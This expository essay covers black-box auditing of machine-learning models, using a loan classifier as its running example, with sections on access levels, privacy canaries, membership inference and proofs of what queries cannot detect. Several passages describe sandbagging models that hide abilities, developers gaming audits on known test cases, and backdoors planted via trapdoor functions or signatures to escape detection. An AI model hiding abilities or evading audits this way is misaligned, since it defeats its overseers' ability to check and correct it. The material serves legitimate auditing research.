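# Black-box auditing of learned systems when training cannot be influenced

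## What an auditor can do with a finished model

Black-box auditing means judging a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and studying the outputs, without seeing its internal workings. The auditor had no part in building the model and cannot change it. Each query consists of one input and the output returned by the provider, which is whoever trained or runs the model. Outside researchers mostly work this way, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), while a company's own staff may see everything. Competition has made many companies more secretive about their data and designs.

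### A loan classifier behind an interface

FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit wrote with a group of banks, describes how lenders usually decide on consumer loans by computer. The inputs include the applicant's payment history, the share of available credit already in use, the length of the credit history, the mix of accounts and any recent applications. A model turns these into a score, often between 300 and 850, where a higher score means a lower risk of default. A separate policy turns the score into a decision. For example, a lender might approve everyone at 700 or above, reject everyone below 600, and look more closely at the rest.

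The developers gathered records of past borrowers, including who repaid and who defaulted, and ran a training procedure that adjusted a large set of numbers (the model's weights) until its predictions fitted those records. Nobody wrote down the rule that leads from an applicant's details to the score, so a reviewer may not be able to find a line that rejects an applicant, as they could in an ordinary program. Instead, the weights act together to produce the score. Examiners at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found auto lenders whose models used more than a thousand variables, and the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) warns that with some complex models it is difficult, if not impossible, to identify the specific reasons for a denial. Lenders face this difficulty even though they own the models, and an outside auditor has much less to work with.

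Suppose the auditor submits an invented applicant with twelve years of credit history, no missed payments and 85% of available credit in use, and the model returns "reject". This shows how the model treats that applicant, but not which detail was responsible. If the auditor changes 85% to 80% and the model returns "approve", the decision for this applicant flips somewhere between the two figures. Much of black-box auditing consists of making many such comparisons and working out what they imply together.

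Language models often give different answers to the same input because they choose each word partly at random, whereas a loan classifier normally gives the same answer each time. A single query to a language model therefore yields one sample out of many possible answers, and the auditor may have to repeat the query many times to learn how the model responds to that one input. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which deals with language models that use tools and work through tasks in several steps, calls correctness in such systems "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that two different answers to one query can be equally acceptable.

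### Levels of access

The usual vocabulary comes from software testing and computer security. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define the levels roughly as follows:

- Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs and see outputs, and nothing else.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words.
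- White-box access opens the whole model: its weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output) and its gradients (how the output would shift if an input or weight changed slightly). The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers material about the model's development and use, such as documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor may have it together with any of the other levels.

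If the lender's interface returns only "approve" or "reject", the score behind the decision counts as internal information that is useful to the auditor. With a cutoff of 600, applicants scoring 599 and 350 both get "reject", but the auditor needs the scores to see that the first applicant missed by one point.

Papers draw the borders between access levels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list fine-tuning on the auditor's own data under grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" describes a company that deploys someone else's model and holds the logs, prompts and records of tool use but cannot see the model's internals. Auditors who report "grey-box access" therefore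 have to list what they had access to.

An auditor who has the training data and code still needs access to the trained model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the same data can produce many different models, depending on the design, the settings and the random starting weights, and that these models can differ in accuracy and fairness. Reading every past loan file, for example, would not show an auditor which of the possible models a lender ended up with. The paper compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component as well. Researchers disagree over how much access auditors need, but black-box access is the weakest kind that yields evidence about the particular model in use.

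### Four different tasks

An auditor with black-box access might want to estimate a failure rate, which is the probability that the model breaks a stated requirement on an input drawn from a stated distribution. For the lender, this could be the share of applicants meeting its published criteria whom the model rejects. Or the auditor might want only to find a failure, for which one such applicant is enough. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which covers computer-controlled machines, distinguishes these tasks and adds an intermediate one, finding the most likely failure. Searching for failures helps to uncover unknown failure modes, whereas acceptance and certification depend on the failure rate.

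A search for failures does not measure how often they occur. If an auditor tries 5,000 strange applications and finds 40 wrongful rejections, this does not show that the failure rate is 0.8%, because the auditor picked those applications for their chance of causing trouble. A random sample of ordinary applicants can give a sound estimate of the rate but miss a rare and serious fault.

An auditor can also check which model is answering. A bank that buys a scoring service may want to know whether the service still runs the version the bank approved. The bank can send the same applications to the service and to a trusted copy of that version, and compare the answers.

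The remaining task is to correct the outputs. A customer who cannot alter the model can still put a wrapper around it, a procedure that chooses which inputs to send and combines or withholds the outputs. The bank could submit each application several times with trivial changes in wording or rounding, and pass it to a loan officer whenever the answers disagree.

### Passive and adaptive testing

Auditors also differ in how they choose their inputs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, defines a passive evaluator as one who draws inputs independently from a fixed distribution, observes the outputs and computes an estimate. An adaptive evaluator chooses each input based on all the earlier inputs and outputs, and need not follow any distribution. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes an adaptive fairness audit that uses the scores already returned to choose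 which texts to query next from a fixed pool of labelled texts.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose an auditor wants to find, to the nearest dollar, the income at which the model starts to approve an applicant whose other details stay fixed, and knows that this income is between $0 and $100,000. Trying $50,000 first and then halving the remaining range each time takes 17 queries. Trying incomes at random would take something like 100,000 queries to reach the same precision.

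But halving works only if the decision flips once. Suppose the true threshold is $31,000, but the model also rejects everyone with an income between $52,000 and $52,100. The first query, at $50,000, returns "approve", so the auditor never tests a higher income. A thousand random incomes would have had about a 63% chance of including at least one in that band. The adaptive auditor saved queries by assuming a single flip, and that assumption made it miss the rejections above $52,000.

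### One failure and many clean answers

An auditor can refute the claim that a model never rejects applicants with no missed payments and an income above $50,000 by finding one such applicant it rejects. Even a million approvals would not prove the claim, because the model might still reject an applicant nobody has tried.

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave the classic statement of this asymmetry for ordinary programs and circuits when he wrote that testing can show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There were 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but its users could not know in advance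 which ones they would ask for, so they needed every one to be right. He argued that as long as the circuit remained a black box, a tester could only sample and might miss whole classes of critical cases.

Dijkstra's remedy was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, he described how a programmer studies the internal structure and reasons that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. A black-box auditor cannot do this. Even with access to the weights, an auditor would gain less than Dijkstra did with the multiplier, because nobody arranged the weights of a trained model to make such reasoning easy.

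One of the two ways around the asymmetry is to test every input. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that this does prove a program correct when the number of inputs is finite, and that tests always show whether the program is correct on the inputs tested. A loan form with 20 yes/no fields has 2<sup>20</sup> possible versions, or 1,048,576. At 100 queries a second, an auditor could test them all in about three hours. But each extra field doubles the time, so 40 fields would take almost 350 years. The largest of the auto lenders' models had about a thousand inputs, and a thousand yes/no fields would give roughly 10<sup>301</sup> combinations.

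Testing every possible input is even less feasible for language models. They read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a reasonable round figure, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible prompts of 100 tokens. A billion queries a second for a billion years would cover about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> of them.

The other way is to assume a link between tested and untested inputs. If a higher income can never turn an approval into a denial, then one approval at $50,000 covers every higher income for an otherwise identical applicant. If the auditor drew the tested applicants at random from the population of interest, then a sample with no failures limits how common failures can be in that population, although that limit is never zero. Most of the justification for such assumptions has to come from outside the test results. The auditor can refute the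 income assumption with queries, but can't prove it without testing every input.

### What counts as a failure

The examples so far came with a rule for which answers were wrong, but in practice the auditor has to supply one. A specification states what counts as a correct or acceptable output, and without it the auditor cannot say which outputs are failures. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 74 studies and a survey of 128 practitioners to describe what an audit of robustness, meaning steady behaviour under changed conditions, should include. In its account, the audit starts from a claim that names the system, its expected behaviour, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. For example, an auditor can test the claim "this version of the classifier keeps at least 90% accuracy when incomes are misreported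 by up to 5%", whereas "the model is robust" is too vague to fail a test.

Even that claim assumes that somebody knows the right answers, and with loans often nobody does. The data behind *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, included 125,345 applications for three-year loans, but repayment records existed only for the loans the lender had funded, so nobody observed whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The data needed for a fairness requirement were also incomplete, because the law forbids lenders to collect applicants' protected characteristics. The platform therefore had to estimate race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names.

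Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever decides if an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) surveys ways of coping with it. The review covers tests of conventional software, but the methods transfer well enough to the loan example.

An assertion states a condition that every output must meet, such as a score between 300 and 850. A metamorphic relation compares two related runs. An auditor who doesn't know whether an applicant deserves a loan can still check that changing only the surname doesn't change the decision, or that paying off a debt never turns an approval into a rejection. Differential testing sends the same input to two systems that should agree and treats any disagreement as a possible fault. A person or a language model can also judge outputs against written criteria, and using a model is cheaper when there are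 thousands of outputs.

All of these checks are partial. A broken metamorphic relation shows that at least one of two decisions is wrong, but not which one, and a model that rejects everybody satisfies both of the relations above. Mughal and Bilal would have the auditor ask what could be cited to defend a verdict. An outsider can inspect a written lending policy, but if a language model marks a decision as wrong from its general knowledge, the auditor has much less to show a lender who objects.

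### Assumptions behind the evidence

Even with a clear specification and careful sampling, a test result depends on the assumptions that the inputs are representative, the provider answers honestly and the model stays the same.

A test is representative when the test distribution, which the auditor samples from, resembles the deployment distribution, which is the mix of inputs the model receives in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. The measured failure rate has little bearing on a customer in a snowy region, who drives in those conditions on nearly every trip. For lenders, the deployment distribution can also shift after the audit. FinRegLab notes that scoring models can deteriorate rapidly in a pandemic or when economic patterns change.

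An auditor can easily overlook the question of whether the provider is honest, because querying a machine feels like taking a measurement. Cen and Alur contrast software with human hiring staff, who can misreport their preferences when they know they are being watched, and write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice. That holds only if the auditor's queries reach the same model, under the same settings, as everyone else's. The provider controls the interface and could send them elsewhere. Casper and colleagues describe a subtler method, in which a developer who knows the test cases adjusts the model's outputs on those cases and leaves the flaw in place.

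The model can also change without anyone being dishonest. Charnock and colleagues observe that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days that a European code of practice considers appropriate for most external evaluations, so that the company releases a different version from the one the evaluators tested. Owotogbe and colleagues note that after release, changes to the model, its data or its conditions of use can make earlier results less representative. For example, if a lender retrains its classifier on a new year of borrowers, the interface stays the same, but the auditor's earlier results describe the previous model.

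## What control over training makes possible

Control over training lets a developer look for a model that has a desired property, whereas an auditor has to determine whether a given model has it. Suppose both want a loan classifier in which a higher income never turns an approval into a rejection. The developer can train several candidates and keep one that meets this requirement. They can also discard a candidate that is too complicated to check, since a simpler one may work. The auditor can't switch to another model if they are unable to tell whether this one meets the requirement.

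Some models are far easier to check than others, and developers who control training can aim for those. They can also arrange the training so that somebody else can check it later. An auditor who arrives after training gets these advantages only if the developer planned for them.

### Properties that hold by design

A simple scoring model multiplies each detail of an application by a weight and adds up the results. If the training procedure isn't allowed to make the weight on income negative, a higher income can't lower the score, whatever the training data look like. The same idea works for a neural network, which consists of layers of weighted sums and fixed functions. If every weight on every path from income to the score is zero or positive, and no fixed function falls as its input rises, a higher income can't lower the score either.

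Such a model needs testing for this property only to catch mistakes in the code. The developer still has to consider every input that depends on income. If the lender also uses the debt-to-income ratio, for example, that input needs a constraint in the opposite direction. The restricted model may also predict a little worse if the data contain real exceptions to the rule.

If incomes are in whole dollars from $0 to $100,000, an auditor who can't see the weights would need 100,001 queries to confirm the property for one applicant, and another 100,001 for each additional applicant. The halving search can't reduce this number, because it is valid only if the property holds.

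Other properties don't follow from the design, but training can make them easier to prove. Suppose the developer wants to show that misreporting income by up to 5% would not change a given applicant's decision. Someone with the weights can calculate, layer by layer, a lower and upper bound on each internal number across that range of incomes. These bounds always contain the true values but are often much too wide. For example, if two internal numbers always equal each other and lie between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the calculation treats them as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. After a few layers, the range for the final score may include scores on both sides of the cutoff, so the proof fails even if the decision never changes.

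A developer can add the width of that final range to the quantity that training minimizes. Training then favours weights for which the quick calculation gives a tight range. A model from ordinary training may be just as steady, but proving it could take a slow, exact search through the network. A black-box auditor can't do either calculation, because both require the weights.

### Verifying the training run

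A developer can also let someone else check how a model was trained. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an untrusted company to train its loan classifier. The bank can measure average accuracy on held-out applicants, but it learns little from this about rare inputs, where the company could have hidden a backdoor. One remedy the paper discusses is for the company to prove that it ran an agreed training algorithm correctly. Cryptographic protocols exist for such proofs. A verifier can check a proof efficiently and will very probably reject it if the company cheated.

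The verifier also has to control the randomness used in training. The model depends partly on its random starting weights, so a company that picks them itself can follow the agreed algorithm exactly and still influence the outcome. Suppose 1% of honest runs produce a classifier that suits the company's private purposes. If the company trains 500 times, it has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one such classifier, and it can then supply a valid proof that the run followed the algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues show that with certain kinds of model, a dishonest company can go much further and plant a backdoor by choosing starting numbers that look random.

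Three methods could close the gap. The verifier could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it sampled them properly, or a group of servers could generate them together. In a simple version of the group method, each server locks in a secret bit before any of them reveals one, and the joint result is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. As long as one server picks its bit at random, the result is random, whatever the others do.

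Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The method also suits a customer who only wants to rent computing power. If the bank relies on the company's expertise to decide how to train, there is no agreed training procedure to check the run against. The method normally can't be used on a finished model, because the trainer chose the random numbers unobserved. *Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that related work on proofs has mostly dealt with the execution of a specific learning algorithm, and less with judging an opaque model whose training process is unknown.

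### Help from an untrusted trainer

A correct training run can still produce a bad model if the data is skewed or the training gets stuck on a poor solution, as Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. They propose checking the quality of the result and ignoring how the trainer produced it. They call this PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard mathematical account of learning from examples.

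*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer can confirm the accuracy with a modest random sample, but whether 80% is good depends on what other models could achieve. If the best possible accuracy is 81%, the seller has done well, but if it is 95%, the buyer should keep looking.

Write L(h) for the probability that a model h is wrong on a random case, and L(H) for the lowest error achievable in the hypothesis class H, which is the set of all models under consideration. The buyer wants to know that L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε for some small margin ε. Estimating L(h) takes on the order of 1/ε² labelled cases, however complicated the class is. Estimating L(H) is the hard part, because it seems to require finding the best model, which is the learning problem that the buyer wanted to avoid. (If the buyer already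 knows that some model in the class makes no errors, the problem goes away, and a small sample is enough.)

In PAC verification, the trainer is a prover who helps with the hard part of learning a model, and the buyer is a verifier who doesn't trust that help. If the prover is honest, the verifier must end up with a model within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. If the prover is dishonest, the probability that the verifier accepts a model worse than that must be at most δ, no matter how much computing power the prover has.

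A prover can demonstrate that no model in a class would do much better than the one it offers. For example, suppose the class contains every rule of the form "predict repayment if income is at least some cutoff", and the seller offers a cutoff of $40,000. The seller also reports that 8% of all borrowers earned less than that and repaid, while 8% earned more and defaulted, so the offered rule is wrong 16% of the time. Any lower cutoff still gets all the higher-earning defaulters wrong, and any higher cutoff still gets all the lower-earning repayers wrong. Every possible cutoff therefore has an error of at least 8%, and the seller's rule has at most twice the error of the best one. The buyer only has to check the two 8% figures on a random sample of borrowers.

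A verifier can learn a rule with a single cutoff without the prover's help. The help starts to matter when the rule has many cutoffs, such as one for each of 10,000 postcodes. Learning a rule with d cutoffs takes a number of samples proportional to d. With the prover's figures for every postcode, the verifier can check whether the overall pattern of errors matches the claim without estimating each postcode separately, which takes only about √d samples. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 100 samples instead of 10,000. This result again guarantees an error at most about twice the best possible.

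Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that the saving can't be much larger than this. For general classes, any protocol that works for every distribution of cases needs at least on the order of √d/ε² samples, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible yes/no pattern. They also removed the factor of two for rules that label a case "yes" when it falls inside a union of intervals.

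*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) describes a more general protocol. The prover sends a model together with a full description of how cases and labels are distributed. The verifier draws its own labelled cases and checks the description, looking only for differences that would change the error rate of some model in the class. If the description passes, the verifier can use it to work out whether the model is close to the best in the class, without drawing more cases. For unions of k intervals, the protocol needs about √k/ε² samples, which matches the lower bound. For unions of k separate rectangles in a fixed number of dimensions, the saving is much smaller, because the number of samples grows roughly as k<sup>6/7</sup>. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class for which verifying takes about as many samples as learning.

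All of this needs a cooperative trainer, an agreed hypothesis class and some labelled data that the verifier collected independently. Some protocols need more. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) considers functions that depend on only k of their n yes/no inputs, with all inputs equally likely. The verifier then needs on the order of 2<sup>k</sup> random examples, however large n is, but the prover must be able to look up the correct label of any input it chooses. For loans, this would mean finding out whether an invented applicant would have repaid. Even ordinary labelled samples are a problem for loans, because rejected applicants have no repayment records.

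A successful protocol also leaves rare failures open, since it checks only the average error.

### Marked records and a control group

Models can reveal whose data they were trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defined the basic test, in which someone with black-box access to a model must decide whether a given record was in its training data. The test relies on models responding slightly differently to examples they were trained on, usually by predicting them with more confidence.

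An auditor who controls training can run a randomized experiment to measure how much a model leaks about its training data. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023), the auditor picks a set of records, known as canaries, and flips a fair coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor computes the model's loss on each canary, which is high when the model predicts the record badly. The auditor guesses that the canaries with the lowest losses were included and those with the highest were excluded, and can abstain on the rest. The excluded canaries serve as a control group because they differ from the included ones only by the coin flip. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the model must have retained information about the canaries it was trained on.

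The fraction of correct guesses can also expose a false privacy guarantee. Differential privacy guarantees, roughly, that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. (This ε is a privacy parameter, not the margin in PAC verification.) If the guarantee holds, each guess is right with probability at most e<sup>ε</sup>/(e<sup>ε</sup> + 1), which is about 73% for ε = 1. An auditor who gets 90 out of 100 guesses right can rule out every ε below about 1.6 with 95% confidence. Even 100 out of 100 would only rule out values below about 3.5, so a serious audit needs many canaries.

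Steinke and colleagues tried this with 5,000 canaries on an image classifier whose training set had 50,000 images. The mathematical analysis guaranteed an ε of at most 8, and the audit showed that the true value was at least 3.5. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. The auditor in this experiment could see every intermediate step of training. Auditors who saw only the final model got weaker results, and these weakened further when the training set contained more ordinary data. Even the final-model audit, which the paper calls black-box, requires someone to insert the canaries before training starts.

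According to *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026), the older approach repeats the whole training run well over 100 times, with and without one canary. Using many canaries in one run takes far less computation, but each canary changes the model that the auditor uses to score the others. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* identifies this interference as the main obstacle to precise one-run audits, and Dagréou and colleagues design canaries that interfere less with each other. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends placing the canaries in the run that produces the final model, so that the audit applies to the model people will use.

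### Membership tests after training

An outsider who wants to know whether a finished model trained on a certain book cannot randomise which documents went into its training data. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares random insertion to a randomised medical trial, and testing after the fact to an observational study. Researchers typically treat documents from before the model's training cutoff as members of the training set and later documents as non-members. But the two groups also differ in topic and style, and newer documents mention newer events, so a method that scores well may only be distinguishing old text from new.

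*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which "blind" methods, which never query the model, did far better than published membership tests on the same benchmarks. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that most membership tests do about as well as chance when members and non-members come from the same distribution. Many of these tests also need the probabilities the model assigns to words, which a black-box auditor doesn't have.

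Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better methods won't make such proof possible. A writer who accuses a company in court of training on their work has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result for a company that hadn't. That requires knowing how the model would have behaved without the writer's work, and nobody outside the company can retrain a large commercial model to find out.

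They also reject the usual substitutes. Comparing documents from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the differences between the two groups, but it works only for recent documents, and the company may have collected that source long before the cutoff. Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts fails because a model can learn details of the published version from other sources. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that had never seen the novels would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because encyclopedias, reviews and fan sites are full of the name.

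Their main repair brings the coin flip back. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it, and later compute the model's loss on the true number and on the alternatives. If the company didn't train on the article, the true number has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking among the 1,000 lowest losses out of a billion possibilities. The site doesn't need the company's help, but it has to add the number before the company collects the article, and nobody may copy the number elsewhere. Watermarks work similarly. The owner uses a secret random key to favour certain words slightly, then looks for the same preference in the model's output. For text that is already public and unmarked, the remaining option is to make the model reproduce a long passage word for word, which would hardly happen by chance. A black-box auditor can do this too, although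 failing to extract a passage doesn't show that it was absent from the training data.

Other researchers try to fix the comparison itself. Even and colleagues adjust for differences between the two groups, much as epidemiologists do. This assumes that the auditor has measured all the differences that matter, and that each kind of document could have ended up in either group. An article about an event after the cutoff could not have been in the training data, so no adjustment can provide a comparable training document. Wang and colleagues use open models with public training data and saved intermediate versions. They compare data that the model met before a given point in training with data it met only afterwards, since both come from the same distribution. This lets them compare methods fairly, but Zhang and colleagues object that a low rate of false accusations on such models doesn't carry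 over to a commercial model with unknown training data. I think they are right about proof in court, but a fair comparison is still useful for ruling out methods that don't work at all.

### Fine-tuning as a test

A language model may have an ability that it doesn't show, because it refuses, misunderstands the task or has learned to answer badly. Getting the model to show such an ability is called elicitation. An auditor who can only query the model can try different prompts, but if none works, the model may lack the ability or the prompts may be poor.

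Fine-tuning gives a stronger test. Suppose a model scores 25% on four-choice chemistry questions, which is what guessing would give. The auditor trains it briefly on 50 questions with correct answers, and it then scores 80% on questions about other facts. Fifty questions could hardly have taught it those facts, so it probably knew them already. If the score stays at 25%, the result is less clear, since the training may have been too short to bring the knowledge out, but longer training may teach the model something new.

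Casper and colleagues list searching for dormant abilities among the main advantages of deeper access. They also note that a developer can let auditors fine-tune a model indirectly, without letting them copy the weights. Researchers have measured what fine-tuning adds in a sandbagging game, where one team trains models to hide abilities and another tries to find them. An auditor who can only send queries can put worked examples into the prompt, but can't change the tendencies the model learned in training.

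### What happens to a test after training on it

Influence over training can also ruin a measurement. Suppose an auditor draws 500 applicants at random from the people a lender serves and uses the lender's written policy to work out the correct decision for each. The model gets 40 wrong, or 8%. The auditor sends the cases to the developer, who adds them to the training data with the correct answers and trains the model until it gets all 500 right.

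The model may have learned the policy better or memorised 500 answers. The table gives the expected number of failures in each case, assuming that a real repair lowers the failure rate to 1%.

| Model | True failure rate | Failures on the original 500 | Failures on 500 new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 8% | 40 | 40 |
| After memorising the answers | 8% | 0 | 40 |
| After a real repair | 1% | 0 | 5 |

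The original test can no longer distinguish the memoriser from the repaired model, because it gives the same result for both. If the auditor had found no failures among 500 new applicants, they could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 0.6%. The same calculation on the old applicants gives the same figure even for a model that fails 8% of the time. Those applicants were a random sample of the lender's customers when the auditor drew them, but the model has since been trained on them specifically.

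A developer can weaken a test without training on it. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates, each with a true failure rate of 8%, runs all of them on the 500 cases and keeps the one with the fewest failures. If the candidates' errors are independent, the selected model will have around 29 failures, or 5.8%, purely by chance. Selecting the best of several candidates is a sensible way to find a good model, but the score used to select it is too favorable to serve as a measurement of its performance.

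An auditor with no say in the training can avoid this if the developer doesn't get the test cases. That is difficult with black-box access because every query goes to the provider, who can save it and train on it later. Publishing the failures also makes them available for training, but the developer needs at least some of them to repair the model. The auditor can describe the type of failure and share a few examples while withholding the rest, but drawing new applicants after a repair is safest. The old 500 are still useful for checking that the known failures are gone.

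## Proofs of what queries cannot establish

Drawing fresh applicants after a repair keeps the test fair, but if a fault affects one applicant in a million, a sample of 500 will almost certainly include nobody affected. Statistical proofs show how many queries an auditor needs before a rare fault is likely to appear. Cryptographic proofs deal with faults that someone has deliberately hidden so well that no feasible number of queries would find them. Both kinds of proof hold only for certain models and auditors, so their premises deserve as much attention as their conclusions.

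### Two classifiers that differ on one employer

Suppose the loan form includes a code for the applicant's employer. Classifier A classifies every application correctly. Classifier B gives the same answers, except that it rejects everyone who works for one company, all of whom deserve approval. The auditor samples from a national pool in which one applicant in a million works there. Later the lender signs a deal with that company, and its staff make up 10% of applicants.

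Srivastava proves a limit for passive auditors by comparing two models of this kind. They agree on every input that lacks the trigger, which is the rare feature that switches a model to different behaviour (here, the employer code). The proof uses four quantities:

- ε is the probability that an input from the test distribution contains the trigger, here one in a million.
- δ is the same probability in deployment, here 10%.
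- L is the gap between the model's average loss on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it, where loss runs from 0 to 1. Classifier B is always wrong on the trigger and always right elsewhere, so L = 1.
- m is the number of queries.

The auditor wants to estimate the average loss in deployment, which in this example is the failure rate. It is 0 for A and δL, or 10%, for B. A random test applicant lacks the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so all m applicants lack it with probability (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>. In that case A and B give identical answers, so the auditor cannot distinguish them from the results.

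Now suppose somebody flipped a coin to decide which classifier to put behind the interface. If no trigger came up, the auditor's estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two true rates half the time, and is then off by at least δL/2. The average error is therefore at least ½ × δL/2 × (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, or

(δL/4)(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>.

Because this is an average over A and B, the auditor's error must be at least this large on one of them. With 100,000 queries, the bound is about 2.3 percentage points. The bound is a little generous to the auditor, since guessing 5% without running any tests would be off by 5 points in either case.

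The same formula gives the number of queries needed to hit the trigger. The first hit takes 1/ε queries on average. To hit it at least once with probability 1 − η, the auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε queries, which is about 3/ε for a 95% chance (η = 0.05).

| Trigger probability ε | Chance that 100,000 queries include a trigger | Queries for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 3,000 |
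| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01% | 3 billion |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises a failure on sight. With a language model, the trigger may only make bad answers more common. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) considers an auditor who has M candidate triggers, at most one of them real, and sees one random answer per query. The number of queries needed grows in proportion to M divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between normal and triggered behaviour, which measures the information in each answer. Suppose a coding model writes insecure code in 1% of its answers normally and in 6% when the prompt contains the trigger. The divergence is then about 0.03, so an auditor with 10,000 candidate phrases needs about 300,000 queries, up to a constant factor. Choosing the queries adaptively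 doesn't avoid this growth, because an answer about one phrase carries no information about the others.

The large error in the employer example comes from the mismatch between testing and deployment. If the auditor had sampled from the lender's actual applicants, δ would equal ε, and the bound would be at most about L/(11m), which is less than one in a million with 100,000 queries. An auditor who heard about the deal could also have settled the question by submitting a single application with that company's code. A passive auditor can't do this, by definition, so the passive bound is mainly a warning about testing on the wrong mix of inputs.

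### An auditor who can try any input

To prove a limit for adaptive auditors, Srivastava needs a trigger with no pattern that they could guess or gradually find. He uses a hash function that assigns every possible application a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The faulty model misbehaves on applications whose number is below ε. He picks the function at random from a family in which the numbers of the applications tried so far give no information about the next application's number.

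Every query then has probability ε of hitting a trigger, however cleverly the auditor chooses it, and m queries have a combined probability of at most mε. If none of them hits, the answers are exactly those of a safe model. The halving search that found an income threshold in 17 queries is useless here, because no application is closer to a trigger than any other. The resulting bound on the error is

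(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound is much weaker than the passive bound because it no longer contains δ. With ε at one in a million, 100,000 queries and L = 1, it is about 0.2 in a million. An auditor who skipped the tests and reported a failure rate of zero would be wrong by only about one in a million. A lender with 50,000 applications a year would see such a failure about once in 20 years. The same rate would matter for a language model that answers a billion prompts a day, since it would fail about a thousand times daily.

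The theorem can't hold for both a free choice of queries and a large δ, because a trigger without a pattern is as rare in deployment as in testing. On average over the choice of hash function, any mix of inputs, including the one customers send, contains triggers at rate ε. A trigger can be common if customers share an employer, but an auditor can also think of trying different employers. Against an adaptive auditor, δ can be far above ε only if somebody at deployment knows which inputs are triggers and the auditor has no way of working it out.

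Srivastava builds such a case from a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves when the function maps π to x. If both parts are 128 bits long, a random pair triggers the misbehavior with probability 2<sup>−128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup>. Someone with the trapdoor can compute a matching π for any x, and so can make every input in deployment a trigger.

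The paper acknowledges that an auditor who could compute the function in the easy direction could defeat this construction by picking any π, working out the matching x and submitting the pair. The function therefore has to stay hidden inside the model as well.

### A backdoor made from a digital signature

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues on planting backdoors contains a construction without this weakness. In their example, a hypothetical company trains a bank's loan classifier and also wants to run a "profile-cleaning" business. For a fee, it tells applicants how to change a few insignificant digits of the loan amount they request so that the classifier approves them.

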